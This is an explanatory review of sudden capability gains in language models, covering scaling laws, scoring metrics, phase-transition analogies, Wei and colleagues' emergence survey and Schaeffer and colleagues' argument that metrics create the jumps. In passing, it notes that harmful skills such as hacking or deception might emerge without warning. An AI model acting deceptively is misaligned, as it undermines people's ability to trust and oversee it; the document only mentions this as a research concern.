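# Sudden capability gains in neural networks: sparse parities, phase transitions and the choice of metric

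## What counts as a sudden gain, and how it is measured

A sudden capability gain is a rise in a neural network's performance that takes up only a small part of the range of training or model size measured. For most of that range the score stays on a plateau near the level of guessing, and then it climbs quickly to a useful level. This can happen while a single network is training, or between sizes, when a large model does well at a task on which smaller models of the same design fail. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues named the jumps between sizes, calling an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

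Sudden gains have drawn attention well outside machine learning, mostly because a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems, might appear the same way. Researchers disagree about what causes the jumps and, in part, about whether they exist. Much of that disagreement depends on how people measure performance and graph it.

### Loss, and how it falls with scale

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random, and nobody sets them by hand. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stresses in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify only how the network learns from data, not how it should produce its results.

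That procedure is gradient descent. The network processes a batch of examples, and a single number, the loss, records how wrong its outputs were. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and each parameter moves a small distance downhill. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. A training run repeatedly computes the gradient on a fresh batch and updates the parameters, thousands or millions of times. When the useful part of the gradient is tiny, or smaller than the random variation between batches, the parameters wander and the loss stays flat.

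A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by assigning a probability to every token it knows. Its cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the correct token:

L = −log p

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 on the right token gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The formula has no threshold. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the loss by the same amount as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, even though a model at 0.02 would still almost always get the answer wrong.

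Loss falls in a regular way with scale, meaning the size of the training run counted in parameters, data or computation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) traces the finding to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017, Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the usual form, a power law with a floor:

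L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is computation, A and α are constants that researchers fit to data, and L∞ is the loss that no amount of computation removes. Plotting the loss minus L∞ against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α. The smaller α is, the more computation it takes to reduce the loss. If α were 0.1, halving the part of the loss above L∞ would take about 1,000 times the computation, and if α were 0.05, it would take about a million times.

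Why the law holds is still unclear. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small transformers (the network design behind today's language models) that learned to predict random walks on a random graph. Their loss followed a power law even though the data contained none. This weakens the explanation that networks inherit the law from the many power laws in language.

### Marks for the whole answer and marks for getting closer

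Most people care less about a model's loss than about whether it can add or translate. They test this by asking it questions and scoring its answers. Four scoring rules are common.

- **Multiple-choice grade** is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option, and 0 otherwise.
- **Exact match** is 1 if the whole output equals the target, and 0 otherwise.
- **Accuracy** is the share of questions that the model gets right. Where an answer runs to several tokens, it usually has to get all of them right.
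- **Brier score** is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, added up over the options. Zero is perfect, so lower is better.

As an example, three invented models answer the question "What is 27 + 18?" with the options 35, 43, 45 and 55. The small model gives these options probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.20, the medium model gives 0.42, 0.08, 0.38 and 0.12, and the large model gives 0.36, 0.06, 0.48 and 0.10. For exact match, we assume that each model writes out the number to which it gives the highest probability. For accuracy, we assume a test of 100 questions on which the models behave as they do here.

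| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Multiple-choice grade | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the test | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.39 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The probability of the right answer rose by 13 points from small to medium and by 10 from medium to large, but the larger increase did not raise the accuracy score. Real questions vary in difficulty, so models start getting them right at different sizes and the accuracy curve is less steep. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in published results, where accuracy and exact match jump while the underlying loss and token probabilities change smoothly.

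Graded scores are better for seeing whether a model is getting close to doing a task, but that doesn't make them the true scores. As CSET points out, a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may well be the one that matters in practice.

The length of the test matters too. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, note that a test cannot register a difference smaller than one divided by the number of questions. A model that answers correctly one time in a thousand will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. An ability reported as absent in smaller models may therefore only be too rare for that test to detect.

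### Two horizontal axes, and what a logarithm does to them

Graphs of sudden gains have either training time or scale on the horizontal axis, and people debating these gains often conflate the two. A graph over training time follows a single network, and researchers can save copies of it as often as they like, so the curve can be nearly continuous. In a graph over scale, each point is a separate network trained from scratch. Large networks are expensive to train, so there may be only a few points.

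*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses "emergence" for sharp gains across scale and "abrupt learning" for a sudden drop in training loss within a run. "Grokking" is when a network becomes able to handle new examples long after it has fitted its training data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report sharp changes on single tasks, both across scale and within a training run, while the average loss appears to change gradually.

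A sudden gain during training can produce a sudden gain across model sizes. Suppose a small model would leave its plateau at step 200,000 and a large one at step 50,000, but the developers stop every run at step 100,000. A plot of final score against size would show an ability that only the large model has, although the small one would have gained it with a longer run. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) hypothesizes a link of this general kind between grokking and emergent abilities. However, a jump between two sizes does not show that either network improved abruptly during training.

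Researchers usually plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. A score that gains exactly one percentage point for every billion parameters is a straight line on an ordinary axis. On a logarithmic axis, models with 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters are equally spaced and score 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100%, so the same steady gain looks like a long plateau followed by a leap.

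Published results have the same ambiguity. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts a well-known case of three-digit addition, in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. Per tenfold increase in size, the gain speeds up from about 21 points to about 64. Per billion parameters added, it slows down from one point to less than half a point. The three results also don't show where between 13 and 175 billion parameters most of the rise took place. Both axes are valid. The logarithmic one suits developers, who plan in multiples and want to know what the next tenfold increase will bring, but a gain that looks sudden on it is sudden per multiple of size, not necessarily per parameter added.

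The same check applies to training time. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for abrupt changes on an ordinary time axis while a model with 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. They report an abrupt change in the statistics of the words the model produced, but none visible in the loss. The study used a single tiny model and measures devised for the purpose, so it is weak evidence for any general claim.

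### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Sudden gains are often called "phase transitions", a term that has a stricter meaning in physics. McKenzie (2025) explains the physical meaning in *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, using the Ising model of a magnet. The model is a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbours have lower energy when they have the same value. When the grid is hot, the two values are equally common, so the average spin, called the magnetisation, is zero. Below a critical temperature, most spins take the same value and the magnetisation moves away from zero. Temperature is the control parameter, and magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes one phase from the other.

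In this model the magnetisation grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous, or second-order. Other properties, such as the heat capacity, still become infinite at the critical temperature. Boiling water, by contrast, goes through a first-order transition, in which the density jumps.

These breaks are exact only in a system of infinite size. With any finite number of spins, every property of the magnet is a smooth function of temperature. A real magnet contains so many atoms that the smoothing is too small to notice, but it is easy to see in a simulated grid of a few hundred spins. Neural networks are also finite, so it makes little sense to ask whether their curves are discontinuous. An experiment can measure how narrow the change is and whether it gets narrower as the system grows.

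McKenzie also warns against equating a jump with the appearance of something new. Liquid and gas differ in density, but a suitable path of temperatures and pressures leads from one to the other without a jump. Some materials also acquire new properties through a smooth crossover. He notes that researchers are still struggling to find agreed measures that show clear discontinuities in language models.

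Some work on small networks uses "phase transition" in its strict sense. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) studies how attention, the part of a transformer that draws on earlier tokens, changes as the amount of training data grows. The loss drops discontinuously at around 300 examples with standard attention, which is a first-order transition, and falls fast but continuously with a simplified linear version, which is a second-order one. Most authors use the term more loosely. Barez and colleagues apply it without assuming that a network's behaviour and its internals change together or that either changes discontinuously. Hong and Hong cite a caution in a review by Bahri and colleagues that deep learning operates far from thermal equilibrium, which makes "phase transition" a metaphor there.

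### Emergence, and three claims that travel under its name

"Emergence" also has an older meaning. Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, call a property emergent when the system allows a new, compressed description that still predicts its behaviour. In fluid dynamics, their example, pressure and total mass are enough to predict a flow without tracking the molecules. They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold. Abruptness is one of them, but it is not required. The others are new organisation as parts are added, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and the use of skills from one task in another.

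By this standard, a jump in a test score establishes very little, and they argue that only examining the inside of the network could show that it has entered a new phase. They also point out that a program that works only once its last piece is in place will show a discontinuous rise in performance, even though the rise is not emergent. The argument is sound, but machine-learning researchers still mostly use "emergent" as Wei and colleagues did.

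Someone who says that an ability emerged may therefore be claiming that the change was sharp, that nobody could have predicted it, or that the mechanism inside the network changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues include sharpness and unpredictability in their definition, but not the mechanism. The three claims are independent. Water boils sharply, but at a known temperature. A skill can grow gradually and still surprise everybody because nobody thought to test for it. And the unfinished program's performance improves abruptly even though the work on its code was steady.

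Claims about a gain's sharpness, the network's internals and the gain's predictability need different evidence. A claim about sharpness requires closely spaced measurements and a statement of which score and axis are used. A claim about the network's internals requires measurements of them. A claim about predictability requires a forecast written before the larger model was trained. CSET observes that the smooth alternative scores for the best-known jumps appeared only after the jumps were discovered. McKenzie distinguishes several senses of "unpredictable", including that nobody could deduce the property from the parts and that nobody did foresee it. The record for language models mostly supports the second, weaker sense.

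Zhao allows that an apparent jump may come from the metric, from the finite size of the system or from a real new mechanism. The dispute has settled into three views. Some researchers think the jumps are real thresholds, meaning that a network lacks an ability until it reaches a certain scale. Others think the ability improves smoothly and an all-or-nothing score creates the jump. A third group thinks the score is flat because the network is slowly building something that does not yet improve its answers. Their best evidence comes from sparse parity, a small problem in which the network must discover which few of its many inputs determine the answer.

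## The case that abilities appear suddenly with scale

The view that some abilities appear suddenly once a model is large enough rests mainly on one survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It reviews published results for models of different sizes and identifies tasks on which scores stay at the level of guessing and then climb. Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and they infer that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They trace the idea to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

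Their curves describe GPT-3 and its contemporaries, which newer models have long surpassed. The curves are still evidence of how abilities arrive, but not of what current models can do.

### From guessing to well above it

Most of the results come from few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before a new question and the model continues the text without further training. The horizontal axis of the graphs usually shows the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model.

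Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models score close to zero until the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. Google's LaMDA models stay near zero until 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. Adding and subtracting four- or five-digit numbers needed the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters.

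MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In the GPT-3 family and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on it. The largest model in each family did much better.

In a third test, Word in Context, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance. PaLM, a later family of Google models, scored above chance at 540 billion parameters.

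| Family | Number of sizes | Task | First size clearly above chance | Next size down | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 8 | Arithmetic | 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 2 |
| LaMDA | 13 | Arithmetic | 68 billion | 29 billion | 2 |
| Gopher | 4 | MMLU | 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 39 |
| Chinchilla | 4 | MMLU | 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 10 |
| PaLM | 3 | Word in Context | 540 billion | 62 billion | 9 |

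The last column shows that some of these curves are weak evidence of a sudden jump. There is no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so a steady climb over that range and a leap at 200 billion would produce the same graph. The arithmetic results are stronger evidence, since both families have a model about half the size of the first one to succeed. But most of GPT-3's gain on three-digit addition fell in the wide gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

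Wei and colleagues also count techniques as emergent if they help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Training a model to write down its working for eight-digit addition helped from 40 million parameters upwards. Across the whole survey, the thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and the survey identifies no general size at which models become capable.

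### Why smooth loss and abrupt scores can coexist

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that scores on particular tasks can jump even while loss falls along a predictable curve. The loss averages over everything a model might have to predict, and any one task is a tiny part of that. They compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days.

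Their examples overlap with those of Wei and colleagues. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and the full model scored 60%. Their examples also include a Google model that writes short computer programs. The share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% when the model doubled in size, after barely changing over the previous hundredfold increase. This jump is weaker, because a model that succeeds 6% of the time already has some of the ability.

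The averaging argument shows that sudden gains are possible under a smooth loss curve, but not that they happen or when. Ganguli and colleagues, mostly researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, say that both the timing and the cause are unclear. They were mainly concerned with the practical consequences. Predictable loss makes a large training run a safer investment, so developers keep building bigger models, but they can't use it to predict which skills those models will have. A harmful skill could therefore appear in a large model without any trace in smaller ones.

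### How common the jumps were in BIG-Bench

A few striking curves could be the result of careful selection. BIG-Bench offers a broader sample, with over 200 tests that many researchers contributed. Its creators, Srivastava and colleagues, proposed two measures of how a task's scores y₁, y₂, … change as models get larger. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas:

Linearity = I(y) / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

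Breakthroughness = I(y) / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

I(y) is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes from a smaller model than the lowest. Linearity and breakthroughness both divide this gain by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. One huge step raises the mean of the squared steps, which linearity uses, but hardly affects their median, which breakthroughness uses. Scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% give 4 on both measures, while scores of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50% give a linearity of about 2 and a breakthroughness of 40.

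The measure needs a reasonable number of models. With three sizes there are only two steps, and the median of two numbers equals their mean, so linearity and breakthroughness are always equal. Breakthroughness therefore can't distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement using only the results from PaLM's three sizes.

Srivastava and colleagues found high breakthroughness in tasks such as spotting figures of speech and a modified form of arithmetic, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). Sudden jumps were slightly more common than smooth improvement when Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand. Their lists contain 67 tasks on which performance jumped, 58 on which it improved smoothly and 45 on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for example because the test had too few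 questions.

Sorting the tasks involved judgement, because two of the authors had to agree that a task was emergent and there was no numerical cut-off for "near-random". Wei and colleagues list identifying chemical elements as a smooth task, while Berti and colleagues name it as one of BIG-Bench's breakthrough tasks. Arithmetic tasks are spread across the categories, so arithmetic as a whole evidently has no single threshold. Performance on modified arithmetic jumped at the sizes in the table, performance on a general arithmetic task rose sharply at about 1 billion parameters, and performance on several simple arithmetic tasks improved smoothly.

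No kind of task stood out as especially likely to improve suddenly with scale. Analogies and distinguishing word senses had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Mathematics had a low share, which surprised Wei and colleagues because arithmetic had supplied some of the earliest examples of emergence.

### The argument and what its authors conceded

The argument has three premises:

1. On some tasks, models below a certain size score at chance.
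2. Larger models score well above chance.
3. Nobody could have foretold this by extrapolating from the smaller models.

People who accept that abilities appear suddenly with scale conclude that only large models have these abilities, and that further scaling may bring others that nobody can predict.

A model can score at chance on a task and still have learned something about it, as Wei and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that scoring long answers by exact match may make small, compounding improvements look like emergence, an objection that Schaeffer and colleagues later developed into a full critique. They also checked the cross-entropy loss of LaMDA models on six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved across the small models even though their scores stayed close to chance.

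They still thought the scoring rule was at best part of the explanation. Three of the tasks that call for a written answer showed the jump on every measure BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. Jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right.

The loss result is also less damaging to their view than it first looks. On the three multiple-choice tasks among the six, the loss fell for the wrong answers as well as for the right one. Wei and colleagues attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. A model that always puts 99% on one of two options, and is right half the time, has an average loss of 2.3. A model that always puts 50% on each has a loss of 0.69, though it is no better at identifying the right answer. So some of the early improvement may reflect reduced overconfidence rather than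 progress on the task. The probabilities of right and wrong answers eventually separated at about the model size where accuracy rose.

The premise about prediction has less support. A flat line extended to the right stays flat, so almost by definition these curves gave no warning. But Wei and colleagues looked back at finished models and did not compare the results with forecasts made beforehand. Word in Context comes closest to a real test. GPT-3's developers saw their largest model fail at it, suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and recommended trying a network that reads text in both directions. PaLM also reads in one direction only, but its 540-billion-parameter version beat chance, so GPT-3's developers had misread the flat curve.

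*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used BIG-Bench's records to predict scores it had held back. Emergent tasks were harder to predict than others, but "not entirely unpredictable". The method could do well when its data already included a related emergent task. This is useful, but it requires having already seen a related jump, whereas the original claim was about what can be predicted from small models alone.

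Some defenders, such as the philosopher Vladimír Havlík, don't rely on the curves at all. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that an ability such as recognising cats belongs to a whole network, not to any single neuron, and arises from simple parts interacting nonlinearly, much as emergent properties do in physics or biology. He thinks people arguing over metrics miss this. He may be right, but a property of the whole network could still grow gradually with size. He also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect a network as much as re-randomising all its weights. If large language models are that sensitive, two models of the same size might turn out differently, and one model per size is a poor sample.

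### Size was seldom the only difference

To attribute a jump to scale, one would ideally compare models that differ in nothing else. GPT-3 comes close, since all eight of its sizes trained on 300 billion tokens. But in LaMDA, the family with the most sizes, the model with 29 billion parameters trained on 132 billion tokens and the next larger one on 292 billion, and the arithmetic score rose at this same step. The largest Chinchilla model trained on nearly seven times as much data as the second largest. These are still jumps with scale if "scale" covers parameters, data and computation together, but they don't show that the number of parameters caused them.

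Comparisons between model families are even weaker evidence. Of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues labelled emergent, 42 got the label because a PaLM model beat chance after every GPT-3 and LaMDA model had failed. On 14 of those, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance, although it was smaller than the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models and had used less computation. Its training data contained more multilingual text and code than LaMDA's, and it split numbers into separate digits. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered, because retraining models of that size would cost too much.

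The scale needed for an ability also fell once researchers knew what to aim for. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions at first helped only models with around 68 billion parameters or more, and it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Another team soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

Wei and colleagues accept all of this. They write that scale is "not the singular factor" and that the size at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. They suggest plotting scores against a model's loss on ordinary text as well. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) did this for a few of BIG-Bench's breakthrough tasks and found that scores began to rise sharply at a similar loss in models of different sizes. The remaining claim, which is weaker than the definition suggests, is that for a given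 combination of data, architecture and training, some scores stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then rise.

### The extension to reasoning models

Berti and colleagues extend the idea to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and let them do much more computation before they reply. Berti and colleagues report that o1 scored 83.3% on a 2024 mathematics competition where GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 13.4%. On ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, GPT-4o scored 5%, o1 about 13% and o3 88%. Berti and colleagues consider these results strong evidence that planning and self-reflection have become emergent abilities.

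The ARC-AGI puzzles, then called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, were among the 45 BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance in 2022. Wei and colleagues called those tasks "prime candidates for future emergence", and they were right about this one. But the gains don't fit their definition of emergence well. GPT-4o and o1 differ in how they were trained and in how long they work on an answer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

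Berti and colleagues conclude that whether a model backtracks and checks its own work depends less on scale alone than on what its training rewards. In one set of experiments they describe, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters began to do both when training rewarded exploration, even if the reward was simply for longer answers with explicit steps. When training rewarded only correct answers, this behaviour appeared in just one of the combinations of model and subject that the researchers tried.

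A second study followed eight models through reinforcement learning. The models generally became reliable at routine steps before their planning became more varied. Both experiments concern changes within a model of fixed size. When Berti and colleagues discuss harmful behaviour, such as deception, they use "emergence" for any ability that develops without anyone training for it directly, regardless of the model's size. Evidence for emergence in that sense has no bearing on whether abilities appear only above a certain scale.

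## The case that the metric creates the jump

Wei and colleagues raised the possibility that exact match makes gradual progress look sudden, but they did not work out how large the effect would be. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University calculated its size and tested the result. They argue that the models behind the well-known curves were improving smoothly, and that the choice of scoring rule produced the jumps. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. Like the survey by Wei and colleagues, it covers GPT-3 and its contemporaries.

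### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The argument starts from a power law. Suppose that the cross-entropy loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters, N:

loss(N) = (c/N)^α

Here c and α are positive constants. The formula has no floor, which suits arithmetic because each problem has only one right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would work.

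Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, undoing the logarithm gives that probability:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now take a question whose answer is L tokens long, and give credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

exact match ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

The alternative score is token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's output into the right answer. If we ignore insertions and deletions, its expected value is L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

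The table shows this calculation for five-token answers. The model size for each loss is based on the assumed values c = 1 billion and α = 0.5.

| Parameters (billions) | Loss per token | Probability that a token is right | Exact match on five tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.007 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
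| 400 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.2 |

Going from 1 to 4 billion parameters removes 1.2 wrong tokens per answer and adds less than 8 points to exact match. Going from 4 to 25 billion removes slightly fewer wrong tokens, 1.1, but adds 29 points, almost four times as many.

On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the curve to larger models without making it steeper. The formula for L tokens is the formula for one token with c replaced by c × L^(1/α), so the curve keeps its shape. In this example, going from one token to five shifts the curve to models 25 times larger, which lengthens the plateau and delays the rise. Miranda made the related point in a 2024 interview that the exponential is already there when the answer is a single token.

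The steepness depends on α. With α at 0.5, exact match climbs from 10% to 90% over a roughly 480-fold increase in size. With α at 0.1, the same climb would take a more than ten-trillion-fold increase. An all-or-nothing score therefore turns a smooth decline in loss into a jump only if the loss on the task itself is falling quickly.

GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check of the formula, under which the loss on the whole answer is minus the logarithm of the accuracy. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters correspond to losses of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22. This gives an α of about 0.8 between the first two models and 0.9 between the last two, so a single power law fits all three results fairly well, without any special event at 13 billion parameters. Three rounded numbers are weak evidence, but they match what Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. The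 formula doesn't explain why the loss on addition falls so fast, almost in inverse proportion to the model's size.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the tokens of an answer are not independent. This matters less than it seems for any one question, because a model's chance of producing the whole answer is exactly the product of its chances of producing each token given the correct tokens before it (the chain rule of probability). The loss is computed from those same chances. The bigger problem is averaging over questions, which they call "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry" in the paper's appendix.

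Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question fully correctly and a 0.01% chance for each hard one. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, its true accuracy is 45%, but applying the formula to the average loss gives about 1%. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so accuracy on them can be well above the formula's prediction and can rise more gradually. The formula also applies to a model that samples each token from its probabilities, whereas testers often have the model choose the most probable token every time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried both settings.

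### Why a small test can read zero

The smallest model in the table gets 0.7% of its answers completely right. If each token is a digit, a random guess at a five-digit number is right one time in 90,000, so this model does about 600 times better than guessing.

A test of 100 questions would probably miss it. The model would be expected to get 0.67 answers right, and the chance that it gets none is

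(1 − 0.0067)^100 ≈ 0.51

The model would score 0% on half of all such tests and 1% or 2% on most of the others, which a reader could attribute to luck. A tester would need about 450 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one right answer, and several thousand to estimate the rate with any precision. With 10,000 questions, the tester would expect 67 right answers, give or take 8. If the answers were ten tokens long, the same model would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts and would score zero on almost any ordinary test.

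Partial credit also makes the small model's performance easier to estimate. A hundred five-token answers contain 500 tokens, and the small model would get about 184 of them right. That is enough to estimate its error per token, even though the same test gives no usable estimate of exact match. PassUntil, a later forecasting method, addresses the same problem by sampling answers until the rare successes appear.

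### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues derived three predictions from the formula. Scores that give partial credit should improve smoothly where exact-match scores jump. A larger test should show that small models score above zero even on exact match. Exact-match scores should fall by the same factor with each extra token in the answer, while edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

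They tested these on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, performance jumped with model size if scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved steadily if scored by token edit distance. When the researchers generated more test questions, they found that every model scored above chance even on exact match. Answer length affected both scores roughly as predicted.

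The experiment's greatest strength is that it changed only the scoring and kept the outputs the same, so nothing about the models can explain the difference between the two sets of curves. It is less convincing on whether the improvement was smooth, because the two largest models differ 26-fold in size and no metric can show what happens between them. That gap weakens the evidence both for and against sudden jumps equally. Schaeffer and colleagues list testing too few large models as one of three causes of apparent jumps, along with the choice of metric and the small test set.

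Berti and colleagues also object that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the paper claims only that they match the formula "qualitatively", without a statistical test. They add that the graphs for the larger test have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest, and ask whether that rise isn't still a significant jump. It is, if one cares about the number of right answers. But the logarithmic axis does show that the small models were already succeeding occasionally, which contradicts the idea that the ability was absent.

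They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic skill. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724. An answer of 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but differs by only one token, so it counts as a near miss. This is a fair reason not to measure mathematical skill by edit distance, but it weakens the argument only slightly, because Schaeffer and colleagues need the score only to track how often the model gets a token wrong.

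### The jumps in BIG-Bench

Anyone could query GPT-3, but most of the other models with reported jumps were not publicly available, so Schaeffer and colleagues had to use published results for those. They reasoned that jumps should appear under every reasonable metric if they come from the task and the model, but mostly under a few harsh metrics if the metric creates them.

To find the jumps, they used BIG-Bench's breakthroughness measure, which they call the emergence score. It divides the total gain by the median step from one model to the next. Across all tasks and model families, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump. Because a high score only suggests a jump, they also used a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. In that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of the jumps were under multiple-choice grade or exact match.

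These numbers depend on the emergence score required to count as a jump. Berti and colleagues report a cut-off of 100, though the paper itself does not state that figure, and they think it is too strict. They imagine four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the steps are 5, 10 and 70, with a median of 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump. Berti and colleagues suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count too, but their example would still be below that range.

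A high emergence score can also come from an unusually flat plateau. Results of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 50% give an emergence score of 40. If the plateau rises by only a tenth of a point at a time, as in 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 50%, the score is 400. The final jump is almost the same size in both examples, but with a cut-off of 100 only the second would count as emergent.

This does not affect the 92% figure, which comes from the hand-made list. But interpreting that figure requires a base rate, because if most BIG-Bench tasks used multiple-choice grade or exact match in the first place, most jumps would appear under those two metrics whatever their cause. Testing whether the metric creates the jumps requires comparing different scores for the same task. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs BIG-Bench had published. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's performance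 jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

A multiple-choice question is a single decision, so errors can't compound over several tokens. The jump comes from the threshold in the grading instead. However, Berti and colleagues count only three rescored tasks and note that one of them, on matching Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

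Like the loss, the Brier score penalises overconfidence, so part of a smooth improvement may reflect better-calibrated confidence rather than progress on the task. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also found that, in other models, some jumps remain under the Brier score.

Berti and colleagues point to several tasks where jumps persist under partial credit, including translation from French to English. The translation task was scored with BLEU, which takes the proportion of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also appear in a reference translation, then computes the geometric mean of the four proportions. Schaeffer and colleagues show in an appendix that BLEU is itself a harsh score. The three-word output "hello there general" gets zero even when it matches the reference perfectly, because it contains no run of four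 words. If each word is right with probability p, independently of the others, a run of n words is right with probability p^n, and the geometric mean over the four lengths is p^2.5. BLEU therefore gives partial credit without being linear, and it exaggerates late progress in the same way as exact match, though less strongly.

The derivation assumes that the loss falls smoothly, so it cannot account for cases where the loss itself bends. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* reports one such case. On a BIG-Bench task that involves transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet, the cross-entropy loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend.

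Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some jumps may be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million, though the product is 88,000, and not every task used every metric. With that many curves, some will look like jumps by accident. This is a good reason to distrust an isolated example from a long list, but it doesn't explain arithmetic well, because both GPT-3 and LaMDA show the jump there.

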